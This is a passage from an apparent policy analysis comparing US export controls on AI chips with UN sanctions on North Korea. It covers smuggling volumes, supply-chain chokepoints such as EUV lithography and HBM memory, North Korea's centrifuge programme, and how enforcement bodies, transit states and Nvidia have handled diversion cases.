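Many small shipments can add up to a large cluster, but the number needed depends on their size. In the Tampa case, prosecutors told the court that the defendants sent 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. An A100 has a little under a third of the TPP of an H100, so the shipments equaled about 125 H100s by that measure. Matching Meta's 16,000 H100s would take nearly 130 operations of that size. That many networks would be difficult to coordinate, and each one would increase the risk that someone informs the authorities.

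The Supermicro case is evidence against the quantity argument. The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in three weeks would be 900 to 2,200 machines, or roughly 7,000 to 18,000 chips, at prices between $227,000 a server (the average in the Thai order) and $550,000. One network may therefore have moved about as many chips in those three weeks as Meta used. If the allegation is right, the quantity argument holds for many small dealers but not for one large corrupted channel.

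The chips also have to reach the same buyer, and dealers who sell to anyone don't guarantee that. The one report of a developer gathering them is a December 2025 story in The Information, a technology news site, cited in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). It said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips from servers that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched". Neither side has published proof. Taking servers apart would make sense for a smuggler, because the most valuable parts are much less bulky than the whole server, and it would make the chips more like the electronics in the DPRK's missiles.

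The quantity argument fails for buyers such as weapons laboratories, which may never want a frontier cluster. BIS's rental threshold of about 760 H100s amounts to 95 servers, which weigh some 14 tonnes and would fit into a few shipping containers. Gerut describes a plea agreement in which the American software company Cadence admitted that employees had passed chip-design technology to a Chinese university. The US government believes the university builds supercomputers that support simulations of nuclear explosions. That case involved software, not AI chips, but an institution of that kind could do a lot with a modest cluster.

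Supply for buyers of this size is plentiful. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, and that a dealer in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. The dealer may have exaggerated to impress a journalist, but if he was telling the truth, a military laboratory in Iran could buy fifty servers from a shop in Shenzhen. It would then need to get about eight tonnes of equipment home.

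## Chokepoints in supply

A buyer who cannot smuggle enough of a good can try to make it instead. The DPRK has done this with centrifuges, and China is doing it with AI chips. How quickly either can succeed depends on chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that cutting off access blocks production.

### What makes a chokepoint

Dependence on imports creates a chokepoint only if the buyer has no willing supplier and cannot learn the production step or design around it in time. In 2020, the UN Panel of Experts published information from a member state that the DPRK probably had to import components for missile guidance systems, but that suitable ones were by then widely available. So although the DPRK depended on foreign makers, no single maker or government could cut it off.

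A chokepoint gives control over who can make a good, but not over where finished units go. No Chinese company can make Nvidia's B300, yet dealers in Shenzhen sell it. Nvidia's strong position makes suspicious orders easier to notice, but it does not stop buyers from reselling the chips.

Export controls are easier to enforce on the machines that print the finest chip patterns than on AI servers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it shipped 44 of them in 2024. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes, and ASML's own engineers install and maintain it. A buyer in Malaysia could not secretly send one on to China, and nobody is known to have done so. AI servers also have few makers, but they are small, sell by the hundred thousand and can run without a visit from Nvidia's engineers.

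### The UN's lists

The UN Panel of Experts used the word much more loosely. An annex to its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) lists 33 "choke point" items for the nuclear programme that the DPRK might seek abroad because it could not make them or because importing them was cheaper. Some have few suppliers, such as maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuge rotors. Others, such as glass fibre, pressure gauges and vacuum pumps, are ordinary industrial products that many countries make. The list helps customs officers know what to look for, but most of the items on it are not chokepoints in the strict sense.

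Four years later the Panel published a similar chart for ballistic missiles. According to Salisbury, it showed 60 types of critical item, 23 of which the Panel had identified as targets of North Korean purchasing abroad between 2018 and 2023. The DPRK may not have been able to make the other 37. It may have had stocks of some and bought others undetected, so 23 is a minimum for the number it sought.

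The evidence is better on the goods the DPRK found hard to make. Most of the table below comes from the Panel's 2020 report, and the later judgements come from Salisbury's description of the Panel's 2024 report.

| Item | The difficulty | How the DPRK coped |
|---|---|---|
| The largest missile trucks | It had no factory for them, for reasons of cost and technology | It modified the trucks it bought from China in 2011, adding a ninth axle to carry a larger missile in 2017; by 2024 it was more self-sufficient |
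| Special steels and aluminium | It could not make enough of the right quality | It kept importing them, and still depended on imports in 2024 |
| Aluminium powder and ammonium perchlorate for solid fuel | Its plants struggled to reach the right purity and particle size | It bought aluminium powder in China, a few tonnes at a time |
| High-grade carbon fibre | It still needed imports in 2024 | It could use lower grades for many purposes |

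Only the trucks came close to being a chokepoint, because they were specialised and had few makers. This did not last, since China had already delivered enough for the DPRK to work with, and the DPRK's own factories improved over the following decade.

Steel and fuel chemicals have remained a weakness for longer, partly because the DPRK uses them up. A UN member state told the Panel that the material in a solid-fuel engine starts to deteriorate after about a decade, so the DPRK will have to replace even missiles it never fires. This continuing need helps investigators, but it does not reduce the number of suppliers.

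### How the DPRK learned to make centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The DPRK began working on the technology in the late 1980s and bought vacuum equipment from European companies, but its first attempts ran into difficulties (Heinonen 2020, *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*). Pakistan then supplied about two dozen finished centrifuges of two designs, the P-1 and the more advanced P-2. Accounts place the delivery anywhere from the late 1990s to 2002. Salisbury attributes it to the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which also gave North Koreans access to Pakistan's workshops. Heinonen thinks the delivery probably took place under an agreement between the two governments.

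Two dozen centrifuges could not enrich a useful amount of uranium, but Heinonen calls them a "starter kit" because engineers could measure them, take them apart and copy them. By his rule of thumb, an experienced developer needs about three years of testing and another two to build a demonstration plant of 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges, so North Korea could have had such a plant by 2005 at the earliest. Foreigners first saw one in November 2010, when North Korean officials showed a group led by the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon.

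In 2002 and 2003, DPRK agents also tried to buy enough materials for 8,000 to 12,000 P-2 centrifuges, according to an analysis by David Albright that Heinonen cites. Heinonen found later purchases of other materials, but no evidence that the country had bought maraging steel, which the P-2's rotors need.

One explanation is that the DPRK had learned to make the steel and the rotors itself. *Is This Where North Korea Makes Its Centrifuges?* (Kemp, 2013) examined official photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting a "tractor factory" in an apparent tunnel. The photographs showed a computer-controlled flow-forming machine, which stretches a thick metal tube into a thin one, and a mill that makes the thick tubes. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued that P-2 rotors can only be made on such machines. He concluded that the DPRK was at least well on its way to making centrifuges without foreign help.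 The Star Tribune reported that Kemp and the analyst Joshua Pollack also found signs in North Korean journals and propaganda that the country was learning to make vacuum pumps, magnetic bearings, frequency inverters and maraging steel.

The photographs are good evidence that the DPRK had the lathes, but weaker evidence of what it used them for. Pollack, in *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, warned that he could not be sure any of them had made centrifuge rotors. The lack of known rotor purchases is also ambiguous, since investigators may have missed some. The DPRK was also not fully independent of foreign suppliers. Salisbury describes an agent who bought pressure transducers, which regulate pressure in an enrichment plant, from a Chinese company in 2013 and 2016.

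The programme has grown so much since then that imports probably no longer limit it much. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Kim visited a third enrichment plant in June 2026 and said that capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. The International Atomic Energy Agency thinks the new building can hold up to 28 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges), according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The research group VERTIC estimates that the three plants together could produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is probably enough for more than a dozen bombs.

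VERTIC's estimate may be high. Arms Control Wonk's *a new enrichment plant at yongbyon* estimates that Kangson, one of the older plants, produces about 70 kilograms a year from 3,936 centrifuges. Three plants of similar size with similar machines would produce little more than 200 kilograms a year, so VERTIC's figure requires more centrifuges or better ones. North Korea's announcement referred to more sophisticated technology, but nobody outside the country has tested that claim.

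Domestic production also leaves outsiders with less information. Kemp pointed out in MIT News that American intelligence had largely judged the programme's progress by counting its imports. A country that makes its own parts leaves fewer invoices and shipments to find. Falling seizures can therefore make controls seem to be working when the buyer no longer needs the goods.

### Salisbury's objection to the term

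Salisbury questions the word "chokepoint" and quotes an expert who called it "problematic". North Korea has been seeking weapons technology for more than forty years and can probably make most of the specialised nuclear and missile items itself. Most of what it still buys is dual-use, and far more countries can make such goods than a decade ago. If a German company refuses an order for a pump, a Chinese company may accept it.

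The objection is convincing for the goods on the UN's lists, but controls on them may still be useful. Salisbury supports keeping them because they can slow production and raise prices, and because governments learn from exporters' licence applications what the DPRK's agents want. He adds that Russia's nuclear and missile programmes still use imported technology, 75 years after its first bomb. The benefits he describes come from making purchases harder, which a control can do without a chokepoint.

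The objection is weaker for AI chips. It depends on the number of suppliers growing, but several steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one to three suppliers.

### The supply chain for AI chips

A factory prints an AI chip's design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies on a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the processor with data much faster than ordinary memory can.

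| Step | Main suppliers | What the controls restrict | China's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with more than 60% of the world's AI computing power; Google, Amazon and AMD | Sales of the best chips | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost all leading AI chips | Making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers | SMIC |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Packaging of those chips | Chinese packaging companies |
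| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea; Micron of the United States | Sales of HBM to China since December 2024 | Stockpiles; Huawei's own memory; the Chinese memory maker CXMT |
| Lithography | ASML, with 100% of EUV machines | All EUV machines and the better machines of the older type | Older ASML machines; Chinese prototypes |

TSMC earned a record 72.5% of global contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include simple chips for cars and household appliances, which make up much of SMIC's business, so they understate TSMC's lead in AI chips. But SMIC's revenue rose 20% in three months, compared with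 11.5% for the top ten companies combined.

SK Hynix sold a little over half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2025, and Samsung and Micron sold about a fifth each. Three companies in two allied countries are much easier to coordinate than the makers of vacuum pumps.

### How the chokepoints limit China's own production

Lithography machines print a chip's pattern with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet machines use 193. The Netherlands has never licensed the export of an EUV machine to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. If 30% of SMIC's dies worked and 60% of TSMC's did, SMIC would need twice as many wafers to make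 the same number of working chips.

SMIC can do this because China bought large numbers of the older machines while it could. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The DPRK's imported machine tools had the same effect, since controlling a product does little to stop a country that already has the equipment to make it.

A second shortage can hold production back even when the first one eases. Ignoring defects, the most AI chips that a country can make in a year is the smallest of three numbers:

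- working dies ÷ dies per chip
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of chips its packaging plants can assemble

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's main AI chip in 2025, uses two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two million working dies would be enough for one million chips, but with only four million HBM stacks Huawei could finish only half of them, and better lithography would not help. The chip controls are therefore more robust than any single chokepoint would be. A DPRK agent can get steel by finding one willing seller, while Huawei has to secure every input needed to make the chip.

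Some steps in the supply chain are more vulnerable to diversion than others. Memory stacks are small and sold by the million, and Chinese companies stockpiled them before the ban. Controls on fabrication have a different weakness, because they depend on TSMC knowing who a design is really for.

### How Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, after the United States tightened its restrictions on the company. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

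The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Two million dies are enough for one million 910Cs, each with a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of an H100's. If a quarter of the chips had failed during packaging, Huawei would still have had about 570,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is slightly higher, at 660,000.

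Nobody had to buy servers through a shell company or move labels onto dummy servers, as smugglers often do, because TSMC believed it was making a lawful product for a lawful customer. The dies also had no American brand or serial number linking them to Nvidia. One false customer at a near-monopoly supplier may have gotten Huawei almost as much computing power as all the dealers in Shenzhen combined.

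TSMC had information that a steel seller would not have. A foundry sees the complete design and can count the transistors, so TSMC could have asked why a fairly obscure company needed so many large processors. A January 2025 BIS rule makes use of this information. Foundries must now presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for it or its transistor count is low enough. Such a rule can work because so few foundries have to follow it, whereas there is no comparable way to make every steel merchant in China ask who the customer is.

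### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's output vary. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The dies from TSMC may explain part of the gap, since Huawei can sell chips made from them regardless of SMIC's capacity. At roughly three-quarters of an H100 each, 600,000 chips would equal about 460,000 H100s, close to Epoch's median estimate of what smugglers delivered in 2025.

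Chinese companies' share of their home market has grown quickly. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' Russian summary, *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei based this on its own data and conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to establish. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts forecast an even higher share.

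But a company's market share can rise because its rivals have left. The 2026 forecast mentioned earlier gave Huawei's chips only 25% of the computing power China would acquire, because it included large deliveries of H200s. Without those deliveries or any replacement for them, Huawei's share would rise to just over 60% with no increase in its production, and China's total supply would fall by more than half. Smuggled chips may also be missing from sales data, which would make the Chinese companies' share look larger than it is.

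Huawei's chips are improving but remain well behind Nvidia's. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will launch two versions of its next model, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027. Huawei's 2025 plan had scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027. According to the specifications in that plan, the chip would perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 16,000, almost the same as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. By this measure Huawei is about five years behind, and the 960 would fall below the limit under which BIS already considers licences for China.

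Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In 2025 it sold a system of 384 of its 910C chips that could outperform Nvidia's system of 72 chips, though it used about four times as much power. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes larger clusters and Huawei's own memory, which could relieve the shortage of HBM. Using more chips suits a country with plenty of electricity, but it requires more dies and memory for the same computing power, both of which China lacks.

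### Two paths to self-sufficiency

The DPRK took at least a decade to go from Pakistani samples to its own centrifuges, and China is following some of the same steps. It bought foreign production machines before the controls tightened, and it is studying foreign equipment to copy it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

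China has advantages that the DPRK never had, including a huge electronics industry and customers with money to spend. But its target is also harder to reach. The P-2 centrifuge copies a European design from the 1970s and still enriches uranium well, so the DPRK could spend fifteen years learning to make it without the design becoming obsolete. If China takes five years to match a 2022 chip, Nvidia will have released several better ones by then.

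A military laboratory that needs only a modest cluster is in a position closer to North Korea's. It can use domestic chips that are years out of date, so the chokepoints give the United States little control over it.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls handed the Chinese market to Huawei. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang has an interest in the argument, but it is plausible. Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker hardware and unfamiliar software. Once they could not, Huawei gained customers who would report faults in its products, and revenue to spend on research.

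Others reply that China had already decided to replace foreign chips. Its national chip fund dates from 2014, its "Made in China 2025" plan from 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls. Events after the United States relaxed the controls also support this view. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and by November 2026 few of the H200s that the United States had approved had entered mainland China. If access to American chips were enough to stop substitution, China should have bought more of them. But earlier American cutoffs may also have made China wary, in which case the controls caused some of the reluctance.

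The DPRK's record gives some support to the second reading. It began work on enrichment in the 1980s, well before the UN sanctions of 2006, and the Panel traced its research on lithium-6, a material for hydrogen bombs, to the late 1990s. But older export controls already restricted its access to Western technology, so the case doesn't clearly show a country seeking independence without outside pressure.

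Each reading may be right about a different kind of control. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese designers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia, so it probably speeds up substitution. A ban on EUV machines and HBM limits how many chips those designers can deliver, so it slows substitution. The United States has been loosening the first kind of control while keeping the second. That combination is reasonable if the aim is to delay China's self-sufficiency, but every H200 sold to China adds to its computing power now.

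## The capacity and will to enforce

Chokepoints limit what a country can make for itself, but customs officers, investigators and prosecutors have to stop finished goods at the border. The sceptic assumes that they do this no better for AI chips than for goods bound for the DPRK. Their success depends on a legal duty to act, the means to detect and punish breaches, and the will of the states through which the goods pass. The DPRK sanctions are stronger on legal duty, because every UN member must enforce them, although some members break them. Hardly any government other than the United States has a duty to enforce the chip controls, but those controls are stronger on punishment, because the United States can fine or imprison offenders within its reach.

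### Legal duty

The UN has no customs officers, so each of its 193 members has to write the DPRK sanctions into national law and apply them. Many do this badly. RUSI's *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea* cites evaluations by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering and checks how countries apply UN sanctions on weapons programmes. In those evaluations, 90% of low-income countries and 55% of lower-middle-income ones did not comply or complied only in part.

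A binding duty still gives a willing government grounds to act. In March 2024 South Korea detained the De Yi, an unflagged freighter carrying 4,500 tons of North Korean coal. *China's Violation of Sanctions Vis-à-Vis North Korea* (Chang, 2025) reports that the ship had earlier passed machinery and electronics to a North Korean vessel near Nampo. Seoul sanctioned the ship's Hong Kong owner but let the captain and most of the crew go.

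The chip controls give a transit state no such grounds, which is why Singapore charged its three suspects with fraud instead.

### The Panel of Experts

The UN Secretary-General appointed the Panel's eight experts, and the Security Council had to renew their mandate every year. The Panel could ask governments and companies for records, but it could not force them to answer, and it had no power to search ships or fine anyone. Its recommendations went to a committee of the Council's fifteen members that decides by consensus, so any one member could keep a name off the UN's blacklist.

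RUSI turned more than a decade of Panel reports into a database of nearly 6,000 people, companies, ships and events in 139 countries. The UN had blacklisted fewer than 5% of the people, companies and ships in it, so a bank that checks its customers only against the UN list will miss more than 95% of those the Panel documented. Aaron Arnold, the former Panel member who wrote RUSI's analysis in 2023, notes that the Council had added no names since 2018, often because Russia or China objected.

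Chang adds that Chinese diplomats ignored the Panel's enquiries or sent obviously false replies, and that the Panel's Chinese members blocked findings they disliked. Chang is a long-standing critic of Beijing and is quick to infer its motives, but the claim about blocked findings fits China's reported refusal to accept a draft on the origin of the DPRK's missile trucks.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The Panel closed at the end of April. By then Russia was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and the Panel had been investigating the trade. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN no longer had a body of its own to investigate breaches.

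### The Monitoring Team

Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024. Russia and China are not members, so they cannot block its findings, and the team can use information from its members' governments. But it has no UN mandate, so no government has to answer its questions, and the states it accuses can dismiss it as a group of North Korea's opponents.

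The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers the North Korean workers whom every country had to send home by December 2019. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 of them are still abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the DPRK government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. That is at least five times what the country probably earned from smuggled coal. The estimate is rough, since the top of the range for workers is almost three times the bottom, and the team acknowledges it cannot verify every media report it used.

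Before publishing, the team notified 35 countries and invited them to respond. It printed the replies that contained new information or described action taken, and offered to publicise the efforts of countries that investigate or send workers home. In its own name, it can influence countries only through praise and embarrassment.

The team's members can do more by acting individually. In late October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union issued a joint statement that drew on the team's findings. It welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over the DPRK's hacking and its workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The DPRK replied that sanctions would "never work". Such national sanctions can cut a company off from Western banks, but they do not bind China or Russia. When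 the US Treasury sanctioned five Chinese entities and six Chinese individuals in July 2024 for supplying the missile programme, a commentator quoted by Chang called the measures "largely symbolic".

### Patrols at sea

Tankers are easier to detect than most smuggled goods, and since 2018 several navies and air forces have looked for them. Their governments share what they find through the Pacific Security Maritime Exchange, which the United States runs with eight partners. Canada had made ten deployments by mid-2024, according to Yang (2024), *China’s Disruption of Maritime Sanctions Enforcement*, an essay for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea. Australia had sent patrol aircraft twelve times and warships nine times by September 2023.

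The patrol crews mostly identify vessels, photograph transfers and report them. In six years, New Zealand's missions recorded four ship-to-ship transfers and reported 33 suspect vessels. New Zealand is a small contributor, but 55 countries counted 87 tanker deliveries to the DPRK in less than nine months of 2023, so such patrols detect only a small part of the trade.

Chinese forces have repeatedly interfered with them. The table combines incidents that Yang and Chang describe.

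| Date | Patrol | What Chinese forces did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Canadian aircraft | Flew too close and used improper language over the radio |
| June 2019 | Two Canadian ships | Shadowed the ships; two fighters later passed within 300 metres |
| April and May 2022 | Canadian aircraft | Flew so close that the crew sometimes had to change course |
| October 2023 | Canadian aircraft | Brought a fighter within 5 metres and released flares |
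| November 2023 | Australian warship | Used sonar near divers, causing minor injuries |
| May 2024 | Australian helicopter | Fired flares in front of it over the Yellow Sea |
| June 2024 | Dutch frigate and its helicopter | Circled the ship with two fighters and approached the helicopter |

China voted for the sanctions, so it cannot openly object to their enforcement. Instead, it accuses the patrols of intruding on its airspace and waters and of using the UN as a pretext. Some of this hostility is probably about foreign warships near the Chinese coast and would exist even if North Korea were not involved. Whatever its motive, China's interference makes the patrols more dangerous and expensive.

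Most governments that overlook North Korean evasion do so, Arnold argues, because they lack staff, have poor information and misunderstand what evasion looks like. Officials expect oil smuggling and hacking, so they see North Korean restaurants and labour contracts as harmless, although both raise money for the weapons programmes. Small states, mostly in Africa, account for nearly 20% of the activity in RUSI's database.

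### China's anti-corruption campaign

China's anti-corruption campaign is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a host state's power to disrupt sanctions evasion. President Xi Jinping started it in late 2012 to discipline Communist Party officials, not to enforce sanctions. But John Park, who ran a research group on Korea at Harvard, told the Senate Banking Committee on 7 September 2017 that the campaign had disrupted North Korea's procurement. North Korean agents bought through Chinese companies, some of which probably needed friendly officials to get their deals through. When investigators arrested those officials, the agents lost their protection.

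If Park is right, a domestic purge disrupted the trade after outside pressure had struggled to do so for years. This suggests that the state where the goods are bought has far more power over the trade than any foreign investigator. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one researcher's account of a secretive business and includes no count of orders before and after the arrests. The campaign covered all of China, so no untouched region can serve as a comparison, and the Security Council was tightening its sanctions during the same years. The DPRK also carried out four nuclear tests during the campaign, the last of them four days before Park testified, so the disruption was too small or came too late to hold up the tests.

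More recent evidence also points to China's power, but it is harder to interpret. In 2024 inspectors at some crossings into the DPRK became so strict that traders had to remove the zippers and mattress springs from their goods. Chang reports that the trade then moved to crossings where inspectors were more relaxed. He argues that a surveillance state must know what happens on its borders, so its leaders must approve of the trade. But Park's account suggests that at least some of the trade depended on corruption rather than the leaders' approval, because arresting corrupt officials hurt it.

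Chang's argument is stronger for workers than for goods, because workers need visas and employers. The MSMT estimates that China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean workers between 2023 and 2025, then admitted about 10,000 new ones in the year to January 2026. Russia went further by creating a student visa scheme to disguise labourers, some of whom build military drones in Tatarstan.

China has shown the same control over AI chips when it wanted to. Its authorities decide whether the H200s that Washington has licensed may enter the country, and few have entered. China is also the government best placed to end the smuggling of Nvidia chips, but it has no comparable reason to do so because those chips add to its computing power.

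### BIS's budget and penalties

BIS enforces export controls on thousands of kinds of goods, and AI chips are a small part of them. In June 2025, CNAS put BIS's yearly budget at $191 million, while the White House was asking Congress for $313 million for the following year. About $55 million of the $191 million went to enforcement. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even though BIS had to handle new controls on Russia and China from 2022. At American prices, $55 million would buy about 100 B300 servers. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three of the cases journalists had uncovered.

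The shortage of officers is worst abroad, where they have to visit buyers and inspect machines. An earlier CNAS paper found in 2023 that a single BIS officer was responsible for end-use checks in all of Southeast Asia and Australia. More officers would help only if they tested the machines, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly had replicas ready for an inspection.

CNAS also proposed paying people to report smugglers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Tips to the SEC's programme have led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Warehouse workers, freight agents and sales staff in Malaysia see things that an officer on an occasional visit does not, so paying for tips may be the cheapest way for BIS to learn more.

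The United States is much better at punishing companies it has already caught. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through a South Korean subsidiary. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, calls it the second-largest penalty in BIS's history. Cadence, a chip-design software company, had settled for more than $140 million in July 2025.

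The maximum civil fine per violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". He asked for a higher limit, and BIS also wants ten years instead of five to bring a case. Neither of the two large settlements concerned smuggled AI chips. Both companies have headquarters and assets in the United States and could not avoid paying, whereas a shell company in Kuala Lumpur can close to avoid a fine.

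Prosecution has been the main punishment for AI chip export violations so far. In a joint statement, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, three more people and one more case than EconoTimes counted. They also claim an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties over the Biden administration, without giving the sums or the periods compared. That is hard to reconcile with the largest penalty in BIS's history, the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, when Biden was president.

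### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

The states that AI servers pass through have no treaty obligation to help the United States enforce its chip controls, but they have done more to help than China or Russia has done to enforce sanctions on the DPRK. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips needs a permit, so a Malaysian officer who finds undeclared servers can now cite a Malaysian offence. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025, and its prosecutors indicted nine people in the Keelung case. Taiwan has the strongest motive of these states to help, because it depends on the United States for arms against a possible Chinese attack.

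Singapore has been the most active investigator. Its fraud case against three men involves transactions worth $390 million, and its police joined BIS agents in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. In September 2025 it asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed inquiry. Singaporean officials complained that they received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a website's digest of press reports. If the complaint is fair, this is the reverse of the DPRK sanctions, where foreign investigators wrote to the host state and got no answer.

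All three earn money from the chip trade, through factories, ports or data centres, and Malaysia and Singapore do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. But they gain little from smuggling and could lose a great deal if BIS cut their access to chips, as it hinted in November 2026 that it might. China and Russia have strategic reasons to keep the DPRK supplied, and nobody can credibly threaten to cut them off. American pressure on the transit states is therefore more likely to succeed, though smugglers may move to countries that pay less attention.

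### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia knows its large customers and can refuse to supply them, which makes it a more useful source of warnings than most customs services. Critics accuse it of not wanting to know more. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on buyers.

The dispute is mostly about Megaspeed. According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, the same month BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It had announced no charges by the start of December 2026.

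The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025, telling them that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had given him permission. The staff declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the email to the Commerce Department later halting its work, but the order of events does not show that the email caused the halt. Public Trust Tracker notes that Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors commonly ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case. The Commerce Department denies doing anything improper.

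On 17 November 2026, fifteen security and AI policy specialists, including a former inspector general of the CIA, asked the Justice Department to investigate Nvidia. In their letter, described in *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) on the site ChinaTechNews.com, they ask whether the company kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself". Under American export rules, a company can be liable if it deliberately avoids learning the truth about a customer, while an honest mistake is much harder to punish.

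Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on the letter. Its board announced a committee on national security and export controls the same day, and a person familiar with the matter told reporters that Nvidia was not the target of any national security investigation. Nvidia had earlier said that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed. That statement is compatible with the "no sell" listing, since a careful company might list a customer before it has proof. But the listing came only after the government had asked for records, and it does not show what Nvidia knew during the two years when Megaspeed was buying.

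Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Press reports citing unnamed officials had alleged that he had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. President Trump said he had not heard that Huang had done anything wrong. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule on rented computing power as the first policy response to the scandal.

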